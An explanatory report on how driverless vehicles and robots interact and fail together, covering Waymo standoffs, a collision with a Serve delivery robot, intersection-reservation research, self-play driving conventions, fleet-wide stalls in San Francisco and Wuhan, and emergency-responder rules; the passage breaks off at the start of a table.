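Most meetings between driverless machines leave no public record, because nothing goes wrong. Two that did go wrong are worth examining. One involved only Waymo machines, and in the other a Waymo car hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot.

### Three Waymos on a dead-end street

On 6 December 2025, two empty Waymo cars touched while turning around on a dead-end street near Kearny and Vallejo in San Francisco. Waymo called it "minor contact at low speed", according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that a third Waymo came from the other direction and apparently stopped when it sensed the first two. Residents could not drive out. One car played a recorded message saying help was on the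 way, but SFist, a local news site, could not find out how long the help took.

Futurism's *Bumper to Bumper* describes a man in a high-visibility vest climbing into the sideways car and backing it up manually. The other car then started driving away on its own but stopped again. Waymo's roadside team eventually drove the vehicles to the depot manually, according to California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*.

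A car making a multi-point turn needs most of the street's width, so two cars can't safely turn in the same stretch at once. A rule such as "one turning car at a time, and the first to start finishes first" would have kept them apart. Waymo owned both cars and could have written that rule without asking anyone. It could also have had its cars reserve the street, as a warehouse fleet manager reserves a narrow aisle, or not sent three cars into it.

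A message might have worked too, if the first car had announced that it needed the next 15 meters of street for 20 seconds. Better classification probably would not have helped, since nothing suggests that either car misidentified the other. But Waymo said only that it was looking into the contact. If one car misjudged a distance by a few centimeters, the remedy is better sensing or steering rather than the rule or a message.

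The jam that followed is a separate problem. It is reasonable for a car that has just hit something to stay where it is until someone checks it, even if that blocks the street. A warning from the two cars could have kept the third away, but only if the third had not already entered the street.

KTVU reports that the following week, several Waymo cars also stopped traffic in both directions at a garage in the South of Market neighborhood because one had trouble getting in. Again, the fleet and the destination were one company's, and holding the other cars a few blocks away would have kept the street clear.

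### A robotaxi hits a delivery robot

The earlier collision, at 6:59 pm on 27 December 2024 in West Hollywood, was between a Waymo and a robot from another company, Serve. The Waymo had a green light. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-9560* (2025), the robot faced a steady red hand, the signal not to cross. It stopped partway over the crosswalk, the Waymo began to turn right, and the robot set off again into the car's path. They made contact at 4 mph.

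Waymo wrote that account itself, as federal rules require, and NHTSA's publishing it doesn't mean the agency found anyone at fault. In TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), a Waymo spokesperson instead said the robot paused at the curb. In the video, the robot reaches the curb, backs up a little and is heading for the ramp when the car hits it. The signal isn't clearly visible. The federal report records damage to both machines, while TechCrunch reports damage to neither. The accounts agree on the important point, that the robot paused and then moved again.

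If the robot did cross against the red hand, it broke a rule that every pedestrian knows, and a person may have been responsible, because Serve confirmed that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot. A driver with a green light is still legally expected to avoid whatever is in the crosswalk. But no rule covered the robot's pause. A pedestrian who stops in the road and looks at the driver is usually letting the car go, but a robot that stops may be yielding, correcting its position or waiting for its supervisor.

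A radio message could have removed the doubt, but only if it included both the robot's plan and the supervisor's next command.

Waymo told TechCrunch that its software had correctly recognized the robot as an inanimate object, and that its cars drive more cautiously around pedestrians. "Inanimate" is accurate but not very useful, because it groups a machine that can drive off at any moment with trash cans. A separate class for small robots that stop and restart would have let Waymo program the car to wait or leave more room. This looks like the best remedy, because Waymo could adopt it alone and it would work with every company's robots, including those with no radio. The car braked hard before the contact, so earlier caution might have prevented it.

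The two machines stayed locked together for about a minute. Both companies said they had been in touch to prevent a repeat, but neither gave TechCrunch a concrete answer about who would pay if a future collision did serious damage. Two companies can manage this through private contact, but ten companies would form 45 pairs, and a common rule might then take less work.

### Reserving a path through an intersection

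Computer scientists proposed a more ambitious solution long before either incident. In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) proposed replacing the traffic light with an "intersection manager", a program that takes reservations.

An approaching car first sends the intersection manager a request with its arrival time, arrival speed, size, intended turn, and ability to accelerate and brake. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's trip to find which tiles it would occupy at each moment. If another car has already reserved any of those tiles for the same moment, the manager rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another. Otherwise, the manager reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation that specifies how the car may accelerate while crossing. No car may enter without a confirmation.

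Suppose an eastbound and a northbound car are both 5 meters long and drive at 20 meters per second (45 mph). Their paths cross at a tile 3 meters wide that begins 6 meters into the intersection. Each car reaches the tile 0.3 seconds after entering and takes another 0.4 seconds to clear it.

| Request | Enters the intersection | Occupies the shared tile | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound car | 10.0 s | 10.3 to 10.7 s | granted |
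| Northbound car, first try | 10.2 s | 10.5 to 10.9 s | refused |
| Northbound car, second try | 10.5 s | 10.8 to 11.2 s | granted |

The northbound car loses 0.3 seconds. At a traffic light that is red for 30 seconds of every 60, a car arriving at a random time waits 7.5 seconds on average, even if the road is otherwise empty. The two cars in this example pass a tenth of a second apart, which is closer than most passengers would like, but a much larger gap would still cause less delay than the light.

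Dresner and Stone tested the idea in a simulator covering an area 250 meters square. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) reports that delays were much shorter than with traffic lights when traffic was balanced and all the cars were autonomous. The advantage should narrow as traffic approaches the intersection's physical capacity, because more requests will clash.

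Early versions caused jams. At first, the manager required each car to cross at a constant speed. Cars that had slowed down after being refused a reservation then crossed slowly and delayed others, until traffic stopped. Dresner and Stone fixed this by letting cars accelerate inside the intersection. In another jam, the manager kept refusing the car at the front of a lane because cars behind it had reserved the tiles it needed, even though they couldn't reach the intersection until it moved.

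The remedy was to estimate each car's distance by multiplying its arrival speed by the time left until it arrives. After refusing a car, the manager turns down requests from cars farther back in that lane until a car at that distance or closer gets a reservation. A car stopped at the line has an estimated distance of zero, so no car behind it can get a reservation first.

### Human drivers, lost messages and false claims

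The design handles lost messages best. If a request or reply is lost, the car has no confirmation, so it slows down and tries again. VDA 5050 protects warehouse robots similarly by letting them drive only on released stretches of their route. A breakdown in the intersection is more dangerous because other cars already hold valid reservations for the space. The manager can send an emergency stop, but if that message is lost, the approaching car has to rely on its own sensors.

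Human drivers are a much bigger problem. The manager can imitate a traffic light for them, and Dresner and Stone extended their system to handle both kinds of car. But a light that is green for 10 seconds reserves a lane's tiles for that whole time, whereas each car in the example needed the shared tile for only 0.4 seconds. The more human drivers there are, the more the intersection behaves like an ordinary one. Pedestrians also need long gaps, and they don't send requests.

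The equipment also costs money. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) acknowledges this and proposes that cars at smaller intersections coordinate directly with each other. A related chapter, *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that this keeps many of the benefits in light or moderate traffic.

Dresner and Stone avoided asking cars for their positions partly because a car could report a false one. They thought a car would gain nothing by misstating its arrival time and speed, because it must arrive as promised to use its reservation. That seems right for a single car, but first come, first served still favors the earliest request, so an operator could have its cars send requests from farther away than a competitor's. The protocol in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban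 Road Traffic Networks* (2014) at least cancels a car's old reservation when it requests a new one. This prevents a car from holding several at once, provided it can't pose as several cars.

### Should cars bid for the right to go first?

First come, first served ignores how much each trip matters, so a car carrying someone to a hospital gets the same treatment as an empty robotaxi looking for a place to wait. Vasirani and Ossowski (2012) therefore proposed auctioning the reservations. Each car bids for all the tiles and times it needs as a bundle, because it can't use only part of a path across the intersection. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2024) describes this design, which includes a rule to keep a bidder from blocking slots by buying them early at inflated prices.

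How much the winner pays affects whether bids are honest. Suppose one passenger would pay up to 50 cents to go first and another up to 20. If winners pay what they bid, the first passenger's car will try to guess the other bid and go just above it. It might offer 15 cents and lose, although its passenger is in more of a hurry. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, the first car can bid the full 50 cents and pay 20, and it gains nothing by bidding lower. Economists call a mechanism incentive-compatible when honesty is the best strategy. This is harder to achieve at an intersection because new cars keep arriving. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) addresses that problem.

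An honest auction can still be unfair. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) warns that some cars could wait indefinitely because others keep outbidding them. A car with an 80% chance of losing each round will need five rounds on average to win, and one with a 95% chance will need 20. The low bidder also holds up everyone behind it in the lane, however much they would pay. A city could limit how many times a car can lose, or give each traveler the same number of credits, but for credits it would have to decide whether an empty robotaxi counts as a traveler. All of this would require an authority, because the losers must accept that they have to wait.

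### What vehicle radio carries today

The standard American message for vehicle-to-vehicle radio is the basic safety message, which the engineering society SAE defines. It gives a car's position, speed, heading, acceleration, braking and size, and a car with a suitable radio broadcasts it about ten times a second. Some traffic signals also broadcast their current color and timing. SAE has a separate protocol for coordinating maneuvers, but most cars on the road have no radio of this kind.

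The required part of the basic safety message doesn't include where the car intends to go or whether it will give way. It would have added little in either incident, because the machines could already detect each other but lacked information about each other's next move. Position messages are most useful where sensors can't reach, such as around a corner or behind a truck. They could have alerted a car to a blocked street before it turned in.

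### Why two good drivers can clash

Two machines that each drive well can still fail when they interact if they learned different habits. The clearest evidence comes from self-play, in which a driving policy (the program that chooses a car's next action) learns in simulation by driving among copies of itself.

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) put ten simulated cars on a small grid. A car gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another car. They repeated the training 20 times from scratch. In some runs the cars learned to keep left, and in others they learned to keep right. Both groups did well by themselves, but a car from one group did badly among nine from the other. Adding 20 examples of the local cars' behavior to a car's training was enough for it to learn their convention, although 20 examples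 alone were far too few to teach it to drive.

In the same paper, a "speaker" program used one of 20 symbols to tell a "listener" program which of three landmarks to go to. That allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different codes, and programs trained separately could not interpret each other's messages. Two companies' cars could have the same problem even if their radios worked perfectly.

Realistic simulations produce subtler differences than a choice between left and right. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a driving policy on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. They set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the cars would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. When they hid the stop lines from the policy,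 its choice changed in only one case.

The policy unsurprisingly ignored those lines, since nobody had programmed a penalty for doing so. It had learned another way to settle who goes first, which worked every time among copies of itself. But this method often contradicted the traffic code, under which a human driver on the main road would not expect to give way.

In a different simulator, where simple programs drove the other cars, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass and met oncoming traffic. Both cars braked in time, but neither then did anything to resolve the standoff. Sisask and colleagues concluded that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. One careless car also appears to raise the risk of a crash. In the training data, cars that the researchers had made nearly indifferent to collisions were involved in 49% of crashes, although only about one pair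 of cars in five included such a car.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving is needed to correct these habits. They first trained a small model to imitate human drivers, then penalized the self-play policy whenever its choices strayed from that model's. The policy trained on the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated driving. The researchers tested it among copies of itself and among recorded real traffic.

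| Human driving used in training | Collisions among copies | Collisions with recorded traffic | Of which the policy's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The percentages are shares of short test scenes, each based on nine seconds of real traffic, so they can't be compared with crash rates on real roads. The last column is the most informative because recorded drivers can't react, and some drive into the policy's car from behind. Half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and 30 hours did no better than three hours.

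More self-play alone doesn't seem to be enough. *CounterPlay* (2026) started with a policy that still had persistent trouble yielding and getting stuck after 100 billion training steps. Its method returns to the moments before a failure and tries other driving styles from there. The resulting policy scored 10.0 points higher against recorded traffic than one given the same amount of further training with ordinary self-play, but as little as 5.7 points higher against policies like those it had trained with. The larger lead against unfamiliar traffic suggests that ordinary self-play leaves a policy dependent on the partners it trained with.

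### Are human traffic rules enough?

Two companies' driverless cars should already have most of their habits in common, because they share the road with people and have to follow human conventions. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. They took a policy that imitated drivers in one city and adapted it to another through self-play, penalizing it for straying too far from the original. They did this five times independently, then tested the resulting policies with one another. Across three pairs of cities, the average success rate with unfamiliar partners was never more than half a percentage point below the rate when policies drove with copies of themselves.

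This result is strong evidence against the idea that separately trained policies must clash, but weaker evidence about competing companies, because the five policies had the same human-trained starting point, map and scoring, and differed mainly by chance. Waymo and its competitors share none of these, though they drive among roughly the same human drivers. The test also measured whether cars reached their goals in short scenes, so it provides little evidence about rare standoffs that last for minutes.

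Even Dresner and Stone accepted that the first driverless cars would have to work within the existing system. They said traffic lights and stop signs met all of their goals except efficiency. For now, a few seconds' delay at a light seems a fair trade for a rule that people and all companies' machines already follow. The Serve collision would not have happened if the robot had obeyed that rule.

The case is much weaker where there are no lights, signs or lanes. Wang and colleagues' adapted cars drove erratically when a scene began in a parking lot missing from the map, and some drove too cautiously to get past rows of parked cars. People manage in such places by waving, reversing a few meters, or getting out to talk. Traffic law offers little guidance there, and recordings of ordinary driving may include few examples to learn from.

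A few default rules for these places would help. Some could be arbitrary, such as whether uphill or downhill traffic goes first, but others have a reason behind them. On a narrow dead-end street, it makes sense for cars that are leaving to go before cars that are entering, because the car inside has nowhere to retreat to and the one outside can wait at the corner. The same rule would also fix the warehouse dead end in which priority inheritance with backtracking gets stuck. In a private garage or parking lot, the owner could impose the rule on every fleet that wants to use the space. On a public street, the city or state would have to set it, or the operators would have to agree on it.

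## Why can a whole robotaxi fleet stop at once?

The standoff on the dead-end street in San Francisco involved three cars and was over which should go first. Two weeks later, on 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights throughout the affected area. These cars ran the same software and relied on the same pool of human helpers, and too many of them needed help at once.

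### The San Francisco blackout

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that officials of the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo on 9 January 2026 how many cars had stalled and when, and that the company's representative declined to answer, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the commission a timeline and a count.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area affected by the outage. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they request confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to go and wait for the reply. Some signals were out by noon, and the cars handled them for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars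 waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park the cars or bring them in. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, said the trouble with the cars began "almost immediately", just as the city went dark, according to The Voice of San Francisco. She may have meant the power failure, which would put the start of the trouble hours earlier than Waymo does, or nightfall, which would roughly match Waymo's account because the sun set just before 5 pm.

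Waymo logged 1,593 stoppage events in the area during those 11 hours. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. Over 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is impossible if only 829 were in the area. The 1,593 figure counts stops, and the average was about two per car. Since each stop lasted at least two minutes, the total time stopped was at least 53 hours, and probably a good deal more.

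Waymo argues that the count includes stops unrelated to dark signals, because a car may have been waiting to merge or standing behind another stationary vehicle. It also argues that without an expert review of a stop, it is not always possible to be certain that the car needed the help it got. Both points are fair, and 1,593 is probably too high a count of the stops that dark signals caused. But the count also omits every wait of less than two minutes. How long cars blocked traffic would be a better measure, but SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to disclose it at a city hearing on 2 March.

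The city's account focuses on the worst cases. SFCTA counted at least 63 vehicle retrievals, close to the 62 that Waymo gave KQED. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire.

### How the backlog grows

Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog of requests. An example shows how one can form, using invented numbers for everything except the number of assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

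Suppose 800 cars are driving in the dark area and each meets a dark signal every 3 minutes, or about 267 signals a minute across the fleet. If the cars ask for help at 10% of the signals, about 27 requests arrive each minute. Seventy assistants who each take a minute per request can answer 70 a minute, so they easily keep up. If the cars ask at 30% of the signals, perhaps because traffic has become more chaotic, 80 requests arrive each minute, and the assistants at first fall behind by 10 requests a minute.

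The backlog then grows more slowly, because a waiting car makes no new requests. Once 100 cars are waiting, the 700 still driving send 70 requests a minute, which is the most the assistants can handle. The average wait is 100/70 minutes, or about 86 seconds, which is annoying for the driver behind but too short to count as a stoppage event.

Slower answers make the outcome much worse. If each answer takes two minutes, the assistants can give only 35 a minute. A moving car asks for help once every 10 minutes on average, so 35 answers a minute can keep only 350 cars moving. The other 450 stand in the street, waiting about 13 minutes each.

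Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The invented fleet would reach that number in 26 minutes. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required an answer, 70 assistants taking a minute per answer could have handled them in 100 minutes. So a shortage of assistants is unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless Waymo had far fewer of them in December. Answers may have taken much longer than a minute, requests may have bunched together after 5 pm, or many assistants may have been busy with cars in other cities.

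In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises another possibility, which he labels speculation. He thinks that when there are too many requests, a poor system for sorting, assigning and reassigning them could make delays grow well beyond what the shortage alone would cause. He has seen companies in the industry with such systems.

Outsiders can't yet tell which explanation is right. In February 2026 Senator Markey's office sent seven American operators 14 questions about remote assistance, including how often humans intervene. None of the companies disclosed this figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

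### Apollo Go in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic officer said that 100 or more cars had stopped. The police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars.

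*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, who spent nearly two hours on a trip that usually takes 20 minutes. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". He could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because of the fast traffic beside him. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

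The police called it a suspected system failure, a term that covers many possible causes. A city transport official promised on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. Five months later, Apollo Go still had not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), and no official finding seems to have appeared since. A commentary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states without giving a source that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and were programmed to stop where they were when that happened.

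A lost connection is still the most likely explanation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought this was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars stopped together. Lu's car could evidently still drive, and a customer service agent told another passenger that the network had failed. But that passenger's screen showed a fault in the driving system, and a bad software update sent to every car could also stop them all at once.

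Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan and that China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars. Some users in the suburbs could order rides again in August. In November, local officials were still describing road tests in one district ahead of a staged return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). Apollo Go has also added network failures, lost communications and power cuts to the known risks that customers accept when they order a ride, FintecDaily reports, but drivers stuck behind a stopped car have not accepted those risks.

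### Cruise's lost connection and Waymo's flat batteries

Waymo's former competitor Cruise had a similar failure in 2022. Over about 90 minutes on the night of 28 June, nearly 60 of its cars stopped after losing contact with a company server, and some of them blocked crosswalks. The traffic lights were working normally. Wired reported the failure the following month, based on internal messages.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in a traffic jam as crowds left the Presidio and Crissy Field after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. An electric car in a jam still has to power its computers, sensors and air conditioning. Some of the batteries ran flat, and the dead cars made the jam worse. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026)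 reports that people watched Waymos stand still for as long as 20 minutes, and that Waymo's staff and the fire department needed several hours to clear them.

| Incident | Trigger | What the cars had in common | What would probably have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, June 2022 | Lost connection to a server | Dependence on that connection | Pulling over without outside contact |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Dark traffic lights | The same habit of asking, and one pool of assistants | Fewer questions, and fewer cars on the street sooner |
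| Apollo Go, March 2026 | Unknown, probably a lost link | Probably dependence on Baidu's servers | Pulling over without outside contact |
| Waymo, July 2026 | A crowd going home | The same jam, with batteries draining together | Sending in fewer cars, with more charge |

Because robotaxis share software, a blackout can stop a whole fleet at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers. Suppose each of 800 human drivers has a 1% chance of freezing when the lights go out, independently of the others. On average 8 will freeze, and there will almost never be more than 20. If 800 robotaxis run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that it can't handle the situation, the average is still 8, but usually none of them freezes and one time in a hundred all of them do. Eight stopped cars hardly affect a city's traffic, but 800 can close its main streets.

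In San Francisco, the software asked for confirmation at dark signals, which is sensible for a single car. Waymo says it adopted the practice early on out of caution and found it effective in smaller outages. It caused problems when hundreds of cars asked at about the same time and had to share the assistants. More assistants would not have helped Cruise's cars, which had lost the connection they needed to receive help. On 4 July, neither more assistants nor a better connection could have recharged the batteries of cars stuck in a jam.

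### Where may a car stop?

A car that can't continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, but the usual definition of that condition doesn't set a minimum standard for where the car stops. Smith has pushed for four years to add such a minimum, which he calls a floor, to the definition in J3016, SAE's standard for classifying automated driving.

The classification also affects what a company can claim. At level 3, a human must be ready to take over when alerted, while a level 4 system has to deal with the problem itself. Smith argues that a robotaxi waiting for remote assistance is level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it simply pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, he considers level 3 arguably the better label. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as level 4, so a floor would put some pressure on them to program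 a better stop.

Stopping in the lane can be reasonable because it requires less of the car than any other maneuver, and if the sensors have failed, crossing two lanes to reach the curb could be much more dangerous. FintecDaily quotes an industry insider who describes the Wuhan stops as a deliberate safety strategy. But on an elevated expressway, a stopped car puts its own passengers at risk too. Zhu thought the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside, and analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that the designers may not have considered what happens to traffic when many cars make a "safe stop" together.

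Identifying what has failed resolves much of this disagreement. A car that can't see should stop at once, but one that has lost only its connection, or is waiting for an answer, can still see and steer, so it should be able to reach the curb or a side street. Nearly all the cars in San Francisco could still see and steer, since over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on, and the same seems to be true of Lu's car in Wuhan. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who defended Waymo's performance, also thought the cars could have resolved the jams with more authority.

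A car can't always pull over in a blackout, because the curb may be full and the next lane jammed. A minimum standard would therefore have to cover what the car does before it gets stuck. For example, it could forbid the car to enter an intersection until it has received a reply and there is room on the far side. It could also set a time limit, so that after 30 seconds without a reply the car turns right and leaves the intersection if it can see that the way is clear.

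China is moving toward a rule of this type. A draft national standard, completed on 16 June 2026, permits remote assistance but does not let the driving system depend on it (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). If the connection is unstable or the assistance fails, the car must carry out a reasonable strategy by itself, such as a safe stop. This addresses the dependence on outside help, but it would not have changed much in Wuhan if stopping dead on an expressway still counts as a safe stop. The standard will therefore also need something like Smith's floor.

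### Would the remedies work?

Waymo has introduced or promised several changes since the blackout. The invented example gives a rough idea of what each could achieve. It starts from the bad case, in which 800 cars request help at 30% of dark signals and 70 assistants take two minutes to handle each request.

| Change | Cars standing | Cars moving | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 350 | 13 minutes |
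| Outage alert, after which cars ask at only 5% of signals | 26 | 774 | 2 minutes |
| Twice as many assistants | 133 | 667 | 2 minutes |
| Half the cars leave the street | 67 | 333 | 2 minutes |
| Triage | 450 | 350 | 13 minutes, but less for the cars that block the most |

**Outage alerts** work best here. Waymo told the commission that a sudden rise in questions from its cars about dead signals now triggers an internal alarm, and that it can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This works well in a blackout but doesn't help in a flood or a fireworks crowd. Marking a region also changes the behavior of every car there at once, so a mistake would affect them all. Police directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the outage, and a car that expects a dark signal and asks fewer questions could misread an officer's gestures.

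**Triage** means deciding which request to answer first. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the city it was creating a triage system. Smith noticed in images from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, and he argues that this is hard to resolve if a company treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. Suppose five Waymos are waiting in one lane, each has asked for help, and a single assistant needs a minute for each. If the assistant starts with the front car, one car leaves every minute and the total delay is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 car-minutes. If the assistant starts at the back, no car can leave until the front car gets its answer in the fifth minute, and the total is 25. Answering the oldest request first could produce either result. Triage can also put a car that is blocking an ambulance first, but it doesn't add capacity, so most of the other cars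 still wait.

**Spare capacity** is simple but expensive. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the city's supervisors that the company can increase the supply of assistants as demand rises. But Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response program, could not tell them how many extra staff it had hired to handle surges, KQED reports. Another 70 assistants would have little to do almost every day. Waymo would pay for all of them, but much of the benefit would go to bus passengers and others who would otherwise be stuck behind its cars. A company that weighs only its own costs will therefore hire too few assistants, and a competitor that hires even fewer will have lower costs.

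This is a good argument for a rule that applies to every operator. Waymo disagrees, and told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. In the same filing it opposed a required response time for customer support, arguing in part that cars will need less human help as they improve. That would be a sound objection to fixing the number of assistants per car, which could soon be out of date, but it is a weak one to limiting how long a car may block a lane while it waits, because better cars would make that limit easier to meet.

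**Staged shutdown** means taking cars off the street in groups before the system is overwhelmed. In the example, removing half the fleet barely reduces service, because 333 cars are still moving instead of 350. The other cars were mostly standing in the way, like surplus robots on an overcrowded warehouse floor. On the evening of the real shutdown, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend service. Waymo then told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This was sensible because hundreds of cars returning together could jam the streets around a depot. Waymo's facilities had also lost power that afternoon, so a shutdown plan can't depend on the depots working.

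A federal advisory committee, since disbanded, had already recommended emergency "break-the-glass plans" for automated transport in late 2024. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had also called for plans, written with help from local officials, that cover lost communications and overwhelmed assistants.

Waymo followed the forecast and reduced its San Francisco Bay Area fleet before a storm on 18 November 2026, then paused the service at around 11 am that day, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection at Oak and Cole Streets, and another broke down on Bayshore Boulevard. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several robotaxis causing traffic jams. There was far less disruption than in December, probably partly because Waymo had reduced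 the fleet early, but no one can tell how much that helped unless Waymo publishes how many cars were still out.

The storm was also forecast, whereas a substation fire or a lost connection gives no warning. An operator would therefore need to decide in advance what triggers a shutdown, such as an average reply time of more than two minutes. Each car would also need parking instructions stored on board in case it never receives the order to return.

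## How do police and firefighters direct a car with no driver?

A firefighter who needs a street clear can point at a driver and then at a side street, and the driver will usually go. The driver recognizes the uniform, guesses what the gesture means and accepts that it overrides the signs, even if that means backing the wrong way out of a one-way street. If the driver gets it wrong, the firefighter can shout or knock on the window, and none of these methods needs equipment or depends on the make of car.

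A robotaxi's software has to recognize a firefighter and interpret their gestures by itself. If it can't, the firefighter has to reach someone at the operating company, who may be in another state.

### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

*China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) lists several recent failures by Waymo cars. In December 2025, one drove into an active crime scene in Los Angeles and could not follow an officer's directions to leave. In February 2026, another drove past police cars at a crime scene in Atlanta, and in March one blocked ambulances in Austin during a shooting. A bystander filmed the Austin car in the way of an ambulance after a gunman had killed three people outside a bar (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*).

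Gioino doesn't report how long the ambulances waited or why the cars behaved as they did. The causes probably differ. The Los Angeles car seems to have failed to interpret a gesture. The Atlanta car may not have detected the police cars, or it may have detected them and driven around them as it would a delivery truck.

In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck close to a grass fire near Redwood City, California, and nobody could redirect it. A Highway Patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to Senator Dave Cortese's office in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

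In an open letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) told developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some cars had failed to respond to flares, smoke, traffic cones or flashing lights. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and dispatch figures give it some support. A Seattle transportation official told Marketplace (2025) that a city like Seattle can have 800 emergency dispatches a day. Most don't close a street, but a fleet that drives all day will come across some street closures.

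Better software is the right fix for much of this problem, because flares and traffic cones already have agreed meanings. Hand gestures are harder for software to interpret because officers improvise them.

### California's chain of command

California has also given officials ways to take charge of a car that isn't responding properly. Its main law on this, AB 1777, dates from September 2024. *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets* (2024), from Assemblymember Phil Ting's office, describes the law as clear guidelines for companies whose cars crash or encounter first responders. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency duties took effect on 1 July.

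The table summarizes the duties. It draws on the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) and the description of the DMV's rules in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

| Tool | What the operator must provide | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
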